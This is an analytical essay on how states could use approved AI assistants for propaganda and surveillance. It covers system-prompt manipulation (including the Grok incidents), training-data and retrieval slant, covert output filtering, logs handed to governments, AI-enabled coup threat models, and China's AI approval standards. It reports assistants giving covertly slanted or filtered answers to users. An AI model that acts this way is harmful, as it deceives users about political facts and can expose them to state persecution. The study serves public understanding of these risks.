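# Government-approved AI assistants as a channel for propaganda and surveillance

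## The scenario and the points at which an assistant can be controlled

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, is a conversational program that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks. Each of these runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents. An approved provider is a company whose assistant is allowed to operate, or has an advantage over others, because a government has registered, licensed, cleared or bought it. People with opposing politics have warned that if a population gets much of its information and advice from approved providers, whoever controls approval can influence the answers and read the questions.

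No country shows all of this at once. The warning is easier to test in parts, because it depends on five links:

- the state decides which assistants may operate, or which ones get an advantage (approval);
- the answers lean the state's way on political matters (slant);
- people rely on assistants for information and advice (reliance);
- their beliefs change as a result (belief change);
- records of their conversations reach the state (surveillance).

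The links in this scenario can occur separately. An assistant that answers fairly could still pass on the name of everyone who asked about a banned party. Answers can also be slanted without any government approval of the assistant. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a *Nature* article which found that, in countries with more state control of the media, commercial models portray the government more favourably in the local language. The researchers suspected the training data, not a deliberate effort. People may also rely on an assistant for recipes and homework but get their political information elsewhere, in which case a slanted answer reaches few of them.

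### Forms of approval

Approval covers several arrangements, which give a government different amounts of leverage. Registration requires a provider to file details of its service with an authority, which then lists it. A licensing system also lets the authority refuse or withdraw permission. The two are harder to distinguish where a service must pass tests before it can register, as in China.

Under release clearance, officials decide when a particular model may be released and to whom. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the United States moving towards this in the summer of 2026. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access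 to them. OpenAI then launched its next model as a limited preview at the government's request, and had a "green light" for the full launch by July 8. The Center worries that officials could secretly make political content a condition of release. It calls this easy to imagine but reports no case of it.

Under procurement, a government buys one company's assistant for its offices or schools and leaves the others legal. Under ownership, the state or a firm it controls builds the assistant, as the Russian state-controlled bank Sberbank did with GigaChat. Blocking rivals does not change the answers of the assistants that remain, but it removes the easiest way to check them, which is to ask a foreign assistant.

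Only ownership gives a government direct control of the model. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that states mostly lack the means to develop models themselves and instead act through providers, which they can legally compel. All of these instruments also have ordinary uses, such as security testing, so the existence of an approval system is weak evidence about what the approved assistants will say.

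### Propaganda, omission and unintended slant

An assistant may give the government's version of an event because somebody at the company or in a ministry wanted it to, or because its training text was unintentionally skewed toward that version. An outside observer may not be able to tell which.

Researchers have mostly responded by classifying the output that users see. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe political figures and separated "hard" censorship (a refusal, an error message or a stock reply) from "soft" censorship (an answer that leaves out something notable). They detected omissions by comparing the models' answers. If enough models mention a war-crimes accusation against a general, for example, an answer that leaves it out counts as soft censorship. This method can't detect an omission that all the models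 share. The researchers also say that intent is often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" without requiring intent.

Studies that count only refusals will miss selective framing. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats political censorship as a subset of refusals, alongside refusals for safety, and excludes selective framing because it does not show up as a refusal. A government that wanted to persuade people would presumably prefer framing because it is harder to detect this way. "Slant" is the safer word for a consistent lean of unknown origin, since calling it propaganda requires separate evidence of intent, such as a legal order or a published or leaked instruction.

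### How an assistant is made and run

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they gather documents, filter out unwanted material, and train the model to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random, but they improve as training adjusts its parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its output. OpenAI says the process takes months. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

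Post-training teaches a model how to answer, what to refuse and what tone to take. In one common method, people compare sample answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. In another, developers write down principles and train the model to follow them.

When a user types a question, the provider's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The software may also add web pages it has just retrieved and notes from the user's earlier conversations. The model then composes its answer word by word with an element of chance. The same question can therefore get different answers, so one odd reply is weak evidence of slant. Separate software, called the output filter, may block or replace the question or the answer, and the provider keeps a log.

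### One question at six points of control

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant, "How large was last month's protest?" The organisers counted 200,000 people and the police counted 20,000. The government would like the public to accept the police figure.

Pretraining probably cannot supply either number, because it ended before the protest took place. It does supply background on how documents describe earlier protests and whose counts they treat as fact. The provider controls this background by choosing the training documents, and a government can influence it indirectly by filling the web with its own articles and taking down other people's. Both methods are slow. Ball and Hackemann rate the computing needed as very high. They rate the effect as fundamental, because a model cannot reproduce information it never received unless someone adds it later. The user would notice almost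 nothing. The best clue is an answer that changes with the language of the question, but few people ask the same question in two languages.

Post-training can teach a model habits that apply even to protests it has no information about, such as putting the official figure first, calling other counts unverified, or declining to answer. The provider can do this with far less computing than pretraining takes, and so can anyone with the hardware to retrain an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). A government can require it by giving the provider a list of questions that the model must refuse. The changes persist, but they are less deeply embedded than those made in pretraining, and other developers can sometimes train them away. A user might notice refusals that vary in wording, which Noels and colleagues take as a sign of training, whereas identical refusals and error messages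 point to a filter. Some assistants also display their intermediate reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this reasoning with the final answer in the Chinese model DeepSeek. In the invented case, the organisers' count might appear in the reasoning but not in the reply.

The system prompt is much quicker to change. Adding one sentence, such as "Use Interior Ministry figures for crowd sizes", would be enough to change the assistant's answers. The best-documented examples come from Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, where the pressure came from an owner rather than a state. WUSF (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates. *The New York Times* later asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts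 that xAI had used at different times, a test described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A version sold to businesses without those instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompt caused the slant.

The same test shows that the tool is imprecise. By July 11, 2025, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, but answers to about a third had moved left, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Crude instructions are also easy to notice. On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. Users noticed the same day. xAI restored the old prompt and announced that it would publish its prompts, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt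 changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts. A line about crowd sizes would be far harder to spot, because it would affect answers only when somebody asked about a crowd.

Published system prompts only partly show how an assistant is controlled. The Decoder also reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok had stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the instructions for each current Claude model, used in some chats with web search off. It omits the versions used with web search on, and an assistant needs web search to answer questions about recent events, such as a protest last month.

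The number most likely comes from retrieved web pages. The provider decides which search index or archive the assistant uses, and the state can block independent outlets or publish many articles with the police count. Publishing can work quickly. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who planted a false claim on a personal page and saw mainstream assistants repeat it within a day. The paper's own experiments concern a government-funded but editorially independent Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Listing trusted sites in the system prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to only 21%. Across 287 answers from the open web, the assistant never cited the public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source, although nobody had told it to avoid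 the broadcaster. When the researchers confined the assistant to an archive of vetted articles, it used only those and declined to answer when they were insufficient. Controlling the archive is therefore a firmer way to control sources than making requests in the prompt.

The language of the question matters at this point too. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that when users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the gap, and Carragher treats these citation results as hypotheses for later testing. Here users can inspect the sources the assistant lists, but by an estimate Carragher cites, they click about one such link in twenty.

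An output filter works in seconds, and the provider can update its rules without changing the model. Users are also more likely to notice it than any other control. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the hypothetical scenario, the user might briefly see "The organisers counted 200,000" before a stock sentence replaces it.

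The last points of control are stored memory and logs. Memory could alter the answer, for example if the provider's software has kept a note that this user once asked how to organise a strike. The log matters more for surveillance because it ties the question to an account and a time. The provider can read it immediately, and a government can demand it later, perhaps months after the protest, to look for everyone who asked. The user would see no sign of this on the screen. Users can learn something from the provider's stated policy (OpenAI lets them opt out of having their conversations used to improve its models), but they can't tell from a policy on training who else may read the log.

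### How an assistant differs from older media

Long before AI assistants, governments had other tools for getting people to believe the police count. A state newspaper prints the same text for everyone under a title that readers recognise, and opponents can still show people the front page a year later. A search engine returns a list, so even if a censor pushes the organisers' count down to the fourth page, the user can still see that several sources exist. A social feed is more like an assistant because it adapts to the user and records what the user does, but its posts mostly come from named accounts and do not answer follow-up questions.

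An assistant gives one composed answer. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that this presents a selection as an objective reply, and that assistants rarely signal that an answer is open to dispute. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) adds that searching, weighing and summarising become one step, so people may feel they understand a matter while losing the ability to check it. Both are position papers, but a field experiment with more than 1,000 users supports part of the argument. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen found that Google's AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% without making users more satisfied. The researchers reported in ProMarket that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5%.

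The exchange is also private. If the user doubts the police count, the assistant can answer that specific doubt, and no opponent is there to reply. Auditors partly make up for this privacy by putting the same questions to several assistants, but they usually use fresh accounts, and a user with two years of stored memory may get a different answer.

Some of these features favour the user. Anyone can ask an assistant why the two counts differ, or tell it to make the organisers' case, which they cannot do with a state newspaper. Assistants have not replaced other sources either. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) cites a large before-and-after study in which people searched the web as much after taking up an assistant as they had before. Someone whose assistant gives the count as 20,000 may well see 200,000 elsewhere, unless the state controls those sources too.

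Each link has its own kind of evidence. Evidence of approval comes from laws and government orders, mainly Chinese and American. Evidence of slant comes from audits of working assistants and from searches of training data for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected. Surveys measure reliance. Evidence of belief change comes from experiments in which people talk to a slanted assistant, and from natural experiments in which accidents of geography determined who could receive a radio or television broadcast. The evidence on surveillance is largely about legal powers and what companies store. Nobody has yet followed one population through all five links, so how they combine is still theoretical.

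## Theories of why control of assistants could change belief and entrench power

Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant theory before AI assistants existed, to explain bribed newspapers, biased experts and unexpected revolutions. Recent writing on AI adds arguments about how long such control might last. Most of this work relies on models and analogies, so its conclusions depend heavily on how well the premises fit assistants.

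### The price of silencing several providers

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models what it costs a government to keep a scandal quiet. In the model, every news outlet holds the same proof that the incumbent is bad, and the government can offer each one money to suppress it. Outlets can publish the proof or stay silent, but they cannot invent stories. If even one outlet publishes, voters learn the truth and replace the incumbent, so the government has to silence all of them.

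An outlet that publishes the story alone earns a from its audience, and if m outlets publish it, each earns a/m. The incumbent gains r from staying in office. Laws, scrutiny and the risk to the government's reputation make it costly to pass money to the media, so the government must spend τ to deliver one unit of benefit to an outlet.

To keep a story quiet, the government must offer each outlet a, the value of the whole lost audience, rather than an equal share, a/n. A single leak informs all the voters, so the government has no reason to pay anyone unless every outlet agrees. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore infer that the others are keeping quiet, and that by refusing it would have the story to itself and earn a. Paying each outlet a costs the government τa, or nτa in total. It can afford silence if nτa ≤ r, which means n ≤ r/(τa). If outlets accepted a/n instead, the total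 would be τa however many there were, and having more of them would give no protection.

Suppose that the outlets are AI providers, a is $10 million, τ is 1.5 and r is $50 million. Each provider then costs $15 million to buy. If there are three, the government buys them all for $45 million. If there are four, buying them all would cost $60 million, which is more than staying in office is worth, so the government buys none and the story comes out.

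Besley and Prat offer some evidence that rulers think this way. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, recorded bribes to the media about a hundred times larger than those to judges and politicians. In Besley and Prat's comparison of 88 countries, the chief executive had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state held at least 30% of the market among the top five newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. This is a raw correlation, and long tenure may have led to state control of newspapers rather than the reverse.

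Approval can help a government by reducing the number of providers. Besley and Prat count "securing all the necessary authorizations" among the costs of setting up an outlet, and they show that higher entry costs make capture more likely. If proof of wrongdoing turns up half the time and entry costs 1, an honest market in the example supports five providers (0.5 × 10 / 1), too many for the government to bribe. If licensing raises the entry cost to 2, an honest market supports only two. Three would enter, because a bribe pays better than a share of the audience, and the government can afford to bribe all three.

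Approval can also make each provider cheaper to silence. Besley and Prat model payments but not threats, so this extension is not in their paper. Suppose a provider's licence is worth L, and a provider that publishes alone expects to lose it with probability p. Publishing is then worth a − pL, so the government needs to spend only τ(a − pL) on each provider. If L is 40 and p is 10%, the price falls from 15 to 9, so four providers cost 36 and five cost 45. If p rises to 25%, the expected loss equals the whole value of the story, so the government need not pay anything, however many providers there are.

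These numbers may understate the effect on AI companies. A newspaper earns part of its income from scoops, but people presumably pay for an assistant mainly because it writes code or drafts their letters. Suppressing one answer therefore costs the provider little (a is small), while losing its licence costs it all its business in the country (L is large). Governments can also reward companies more easily when they have other business interests. Until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three newspapers, and Besley and Prat note that it could benefit from limits on Asian car imports. A government could similarly reward an AI provider that sells cloud computing to its ministries.

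However, providers may doubt that the government would carry out a threat to revoke their licences, especially if several of them publish a story together. Revocation would not suppress a story that is already out, and it would deprive users of a service they like.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes one honest outlet informs everybody. Other newspapers can repeat a scoop the next morning, but an assistant's answer reaches only the person who asked. If three of four providers stay silent and users rarely compare answers, the government has kept most people uninformed without buying the fourth. Several assistants that run on the same model also offer less protection than the same number of independent ones. Having many providers would therefore protect people less than the formula implies.

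More outlets don't help against every kind of bias. Besley and Prat cite models in which slant comes from reporters' ideology or from readers who like to have their views confirmed, and in those models extra outlets can make the slant worse. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) applies the capture argument to information platforms in general, not just AI, while allowing that AI may make them more attractive targets.

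### Persuading people who know that the source is biased

A government could use assistants to influence even people who know it controls them and might therefore discount the answers. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a biased source can influence people who are fully rational and know how it selects its information. Its example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to sway a judge, and the same arithmetic applies to a government and its public.

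Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that the government is competent, and will support it if that chance reaches 50%. With no further information, nobody supports it. If the assistant always reported the truth, people would support the government 30% of the time. The government can win support more often by committing the assistant to a publicly known rule. The assistant always gives a good report when the government is competent. When the government is incompetent, the assistant gives a good report three times in seven and reports the failure otherwise.

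A good report then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the good reports are true (0.3/0.6), so a person who reads one puts the chance of competence at 50% and supports the government. Support rises to 60%, even though everyone knows both the rule and that the government is competent only 30% of the time.

Under this rule, the assistant's good reports are believable because it also admits failures. An assistant that praised the government every time would persuade none of these people. So an audit that finds some criticism of the government in an assistant's answers is only weak evidence that the government doesn't control the assistant.

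People gain nothing from following this assistant. They are right 70% of the time, just as they would be if they ignored it and never supported the government.

An independent source reduces what the government can achieve. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain how to include one, and the table applies their method to this example, using figures that are not in their paper. The source reports "competent" or "incompetent" and is right with the stated probability, whichever is true. The government knows about the source and chooses its best rule in response.

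| Accuracy of the independent source | Support if the assistant reveals nothing | Support under the government's best rule |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 38% | 43% |
| 95% | 32% | 35% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

With a source that is right 80% of the time, the original rule would win support only 30% of the time, because a contradiction from the source outweighs the assistant's praise. The government's best response is to have the assistant give a strong endorsement only one time in six, so that people trust it enough to keep supporting the government even when the source disagrees. Control of the assistant then adds only five percentage points to the support the government would get if the assistant revealed nothing.

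A source that only exposes failures is much less useful. Suppose a newspaper catches an incompetent government half the time and otherwise prints nothing. The government can respond by having the assistant praise it six times in seven when it is incompetent. People treat the newspaper's silence as a good sign, so support stays at 60%. In this example, the newspaper lowers support only if it catches more than four-sevenths of the failures.

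Competition between sources can also help the listener. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) studies a listener who chooses one of several senders. If the senders are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences, the listener gets the whole benefit of the information. Four providers that follow the same ministry's instructions would presumably not compete this way.

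In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye tested part of the theory in a laboratory. A single sender used a noisy signal and the receivers followed it, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. When two senders reported publicly one after the other, together they revealed more information than a single sender did.

An assistant can also tailor its answers to each user, while a newspaper has to print one report for everyone. Suppose half the public will support the government if they think there is at least a 40% chance it is competent, and the other half only if they think the chance is at least 60%. The best rule for what a newspaper reports gets the government 50% support on average. An assistant can use a separate rule for each half and get 75% support from the first and 50% from the second, or 62.5% overall. The advantage disappears if users show each other their answers.

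All this assumes that the government sticks to its rule, even when the rule requires unflattering reports, and that people know the rule and draw the right conclusions from it. A provider can build such a rule into a model, but a government under pressure could have the provider change the system prompt overnight. Few users know what instructions their assistant follows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as one who can't, so 60% is a ceiling for a public that understands what it is reading. The ceiling doesn't apply to people who wrongly trust the assistant, which could praise the government every time and win all of them over. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually respond.

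Kamenica and Gentzkow also say that their method does not extend easily to listeners who receive private messages and care about what the other listeners will do. Someone deciding whether to join a protest is in that position.

### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, bases a theory of revolution on people's reluctance to protest alone. People who dislike their government often pretend to support it, which Kuran calls preference falsification. In the model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of hiding their private view. Speaking out becomes less risky as the opposition appears to grow, and each person has a point at which doing so becomes worthwhile.

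An invented example shows how much can depend on one person. Five people all dislike the government. Ann will protest whatever the others do. Ben and Carla will each join once two others are protesting, Dev once three are, and Eva once four are. Ann protests and nobody joins her. But if a minor insult lowers Ben's requirement from two to one, he joins Ann, which is enough for Carla, then Dev, then Eva. Support for the government has collapsed even though only Ben's opinion of it has changed, and only slightly.

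This could explain why even well-informed people fail to foresee revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December, his aides were still trying to arrange a new place of exile for the following April, when his permission to stay in France would end. The theory is easy to apply after a revolution but hard to test beforehand, because nobody can observe the tipping points.

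If Kuran is right, a government has more to fear from people learning about one another than from criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models, arguing that information threatens a regime by creating the shared expectations that make collective action possible, and that regimes therefore censor selectively. An assistant could truthfully tell Ben that the economy is doing badly without doing the government much harm, as long as it didn't mention that Ann is protesting or that thousands of other users had asked the same question that week.

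More exactly, Ben lacks common knowledge, which the political scientist Michael Chwe uses to explain how people coordinate. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe (1998), in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, argued that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems, and that mass ceremonies help constitute power by producing common knowledge. For example, millions of people may privately want to march, and each would if a million others did, yet they all stay home because their willingness isn't common knowledge.

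A field experiment in Mexico supports the idea. Eric Arias tested a radio drama against domestic violence in a rural community in Oaxaca. The drama did not significantly change the attitudes of people who listened on a CD player at home. It did have an effect when it played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where listeners knew that others were hearing it too. Chwe describes the experiment in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015), which Henry Farrell posted on the site Good Authority.

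Asking an assistant a question is more like listening to the CD at home. Users with the same doubts may each get a reassuring answer and conclude that they are alone. But the Mexican result also counts against using assistants for propaganda, because private messages moved people less than public ones. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* gives the example of a presidential inauguration, which matters mostly because viewers know that everyone else is watching. A government that relied on private answers would lose this effect. Private assistants therefore seem better suited to keeping opponents apart than to producing enthusiasm, for which a government could still use state television.

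People also have other ways to find each other. Chwe and colleagues surveyed 876 participants in the Los Angeles immigration marches of May 2006, which drew about half a million people, and only 19% had learned of the rally through the internet. Users can also make an evasive answer public by posting a screenshot. The government would have to control much more than the assistants for private answers to isolate people.

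### How control could last

Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many modern rulers survive less by terror than by convincing the public that they are competent. An informed minority can see when a ruler is incompetent, so the ruler must bribe or censor its members to stop them from telling everyone else. Approved assistants would suit this strategy because they could give most people the flattering account and leave out the minority's. Some governments seem interested in using assistants this way. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention or of politically aligned national models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others. The strategy is clearly weaker in a deep recession, because people experience job losses directly.

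A leader might also use AI to seize power without persuading the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who takes power by force has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. AI systems that did these people's work would remove that check. The danger is greatest if the systems obey one leader, if someone has secretly trained them to do so, or if only a small group can use the most capable ones. Government approval matters here because it determines which models ministries and armies use. But the argument depends on AI systems being able to replace much of a state's workforce, so finding slant in a chat assistant does little to test it.

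Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that requires no plot. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarise it as a gradual loss of control in which the economy, culture and states each drift away from human preferences. Part of the reasoning is that a state that needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to give them something in return, and it needs them less as AI takes over their work. If citizens also depended on approved assistants for their picture of politics, they would have less leverage and might not notice the loss.

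Beliefs could also become self-reinforcing. Models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from models, and developers train the next models on the result. Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using simulations and records of how people used GPT models. They found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but new versions also bring new users and uses, which might explain the drops instead.

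A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when such a loop would matter. Suppose each new assistant leans two percentage points further towards the government than the text its users write, and users move a quarter of the way towards the assistant. Opinion then shifts by half a point per generation, and the shift keeps accumulating if nothing counters it. If outside evidence, such as prices in the shops, pulls opinion a tenth of the way back each time, the shift levels off at five points (0.5/0.1). If it pulls opinion half of the way back, the shift levels off at one point. The example suggests that lock-in depends on weak outside evidence at least as much as on the strength of the slant.

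It is much easier to argue that control of assistants could prolong a government's power than that it could make that power permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a stable and unremovable totalitarian regime among the outcomes from which humanity could never recover. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a claim of permanent disempowerment must establish that authority passes to AI-mediated systems, that people lose meaningful influence, and that every realistic way of regaining it disappears. Each step needs its own argument, and delegation alone doesn't establish the last one, because people may still be able to replace the systems. With approved assistants, the ways of regaining influence include elections, courts, foreign assistants and open-weight models on private computers. A determined government could block several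 of these, but none of the theories shows that it could block all of them indefinitely.

### The ruler's need for information

A ruler who frightens people into silence can't easily find out what they think. *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 1998) calls this the dictator's dilemma: the more power rulers have over their subjects, the less they can trust their subjects' claims of loyalty. Kuran describes rulers who badly misjudged their position. Louis XVI saw the middle class as his strongest base of support shortly before it formed the backbone of the French Revolution. The Russian Tsar apparently believed until his last day in power that the movement against him was too weak to succeed. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe.

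Controlled assistants could make it even harder for a government to learn bad news. For example, during a food shortage in a remote province, local officials might report normal supplies because they fear blame. If censors delete complaints from the web, the assistant's search will find none, and if the provider has told the assistant to prefer official figures, it will repeat the false report. A minister whose staff use the same assistant to prepare the morning briefing would then read that supplies are normal. Censorship and instructions meant to keep bad news from the public would also have kept it from the government.

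*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) makes a broader version of this case. Authoritarian governments already lack the corrections that elections and a free press provide. Software trained on data distorted by fear and censorship will repeat the distortions, and it may make them more convincing because the output looks objective. Similarly, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires accurate sensing of the surroundings. By this definition, a ruler with complete control of the assistants can still lose control of the country if their output is distorted.

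This is a serious objection to the idea of a perfectly stable, AI-assisted regime, but a weaker one to the idea that control of assistants would harm people. Poor information leads to poor decisions, and the public may suffer from them long before the ruler does. Under Kuran's theory, a hated government can look secure for many years until a small event reveals how unpopular it is. Farrell, Newman and Wallace also think a deluded ruler could be more dangerous to other countries.

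A ruler might try to escape the dilemma by keeping an uncensored assistant for trusted officials. This would help with the food shortage if the facts were written down somewhere. But it would create a group of insiders who know how bad things are, and in Guriev and Treisman's account, a ruler has most reason to fear the well-informed. Better software also would not reveal opinions that people never express.

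Assistants may help a government get around that last difficulty, because they collect information as well as distribute it. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Conversation logs, if a government can get them, may be the closest it could come to holding such a ballot. People ask assistants about debts, illnesses and emigration when they think nobody else is listening. A ministry could count how many users in each district had asked about flour shortages, without identifying any of them. In the example of the five protesters, it could discover that Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva were unhappy while they still looked loyal, and fix the grievance or arrest Ann before Ben saw her protest. Newspapers can't collect this information for a ruler, and informers are expensive and collect it badly.

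A government might not learn public opinion reliably from assistant logs. Questions are poor evidence of opinions, since a student who asks about a banned party may be writing an essay. A subordinate who summarises the logs and is afraid to report a food shortage will also be afraid to report mass discontent. If the assistant's slant has changed what people believe, the logs partly reflect the government's own messages. People are also candid only while they think their conversations are private.

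Because of the last problem, the ruler would have to choose between using the logs to make arrests and using them to stay informed. If arrests followed from the logs, people would soon learn to falsify their preferences to the assistant too, and the ruler would again not know what they thought. A ruler who used the logs only for statistics could stay informed for much longer, and could respond to complaints early enough to prevent unrest. Such a government might be harder to remove than one that relied on fear, though partly because it would have to give people some of what they wanted.

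## China's approval system for AI services

Before a company offers an assistant to the public in mainland China, it must assess the assistant against a list of political and other risks and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government ministries and agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures took effect that August.

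The filing procedure predates AI assistants. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules for the law firm Han Kun, traces it to March 2022, since when companies have had to assess and file recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. In January 2023, a second set of rules extended filing to AI-generated text, voices and images.

### What the Measures require

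Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, or harms "the nation's image", along with terrorism, obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information. Its clauses on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property would be ordinary in a European law. The political terms are broad enough to give officials wide discretion. In the earlier example of the protest, an official who disliked the organisers' count could call it false or harmful to the nation's image.

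Article 17 requires the assessment and the filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but it presumably covers a general assistant with a large audience. The Measures do not apply to research or internal use, so a company can train any model it doesn't offer to the public.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of what its assistant writes, much as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. If the assistant produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Regulators can suspend the service for serious violations or if the provider refuses to make corrections.

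An earlier, stricter draft would have subjected every model to a government review and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final version dropped both provisions and requires effective measures rather than results. Dropping the fine probably made little difference to large companies, since a suspension would cost them far more.

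### How the law became a test

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets requirements that engineers can measure, unlike the requirement that a model uphold socialist values. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document, known as TC260-003, as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

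The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness, which matter for services such as medical information.

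Only a few of the 31 items on the list are political in a narrow sense. Most would fit in a consumer-protection code, and a company that works through the list will mostly be doing things users want.

Before pretraining, the company must sample each source of training text and exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A source can be a whole web domain, so a foreign newspaper with objectionable material in 6% of its articles would be excluded entirely, including its sports pages. The company then filters what remains. In the suggested checks, people inspect at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must pass, and software inspects at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must pass. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week.

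The finished model faces three tests, each based on a bank of questions that the assessors update monthly.

| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
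| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% rate is in the main text of the standard. The two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", although the main text requires a model to answer all questions except obviously extreme or provocative ones.

The 90% requirement applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by putting an output filter over a model that often gives forbidden answers. It has to change the model itself, probably in post-training, and users are less likely to notice that than a filter. If the company publishes the model's weights, they will include those changes.

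### Why a limit on refusals favours approved answers

The third test prevents a model from passing by refusing every political question, which would be the safest policy if the standard tested only for forbidden content. The test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. A model fails if it refuses more than 15 questions in a sample of 300.

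Suppose a company's bank has 500 questions, including 20 on the political system and 20 on history. If the model refuses only the 20 on the political system, its refusal rate is 4% and it should pass. If it also refuses the 20 on history, the rate is 8% and it should fail. The model can therefore refuse every question on one subject of this size, but it must answer nearly all the rest.

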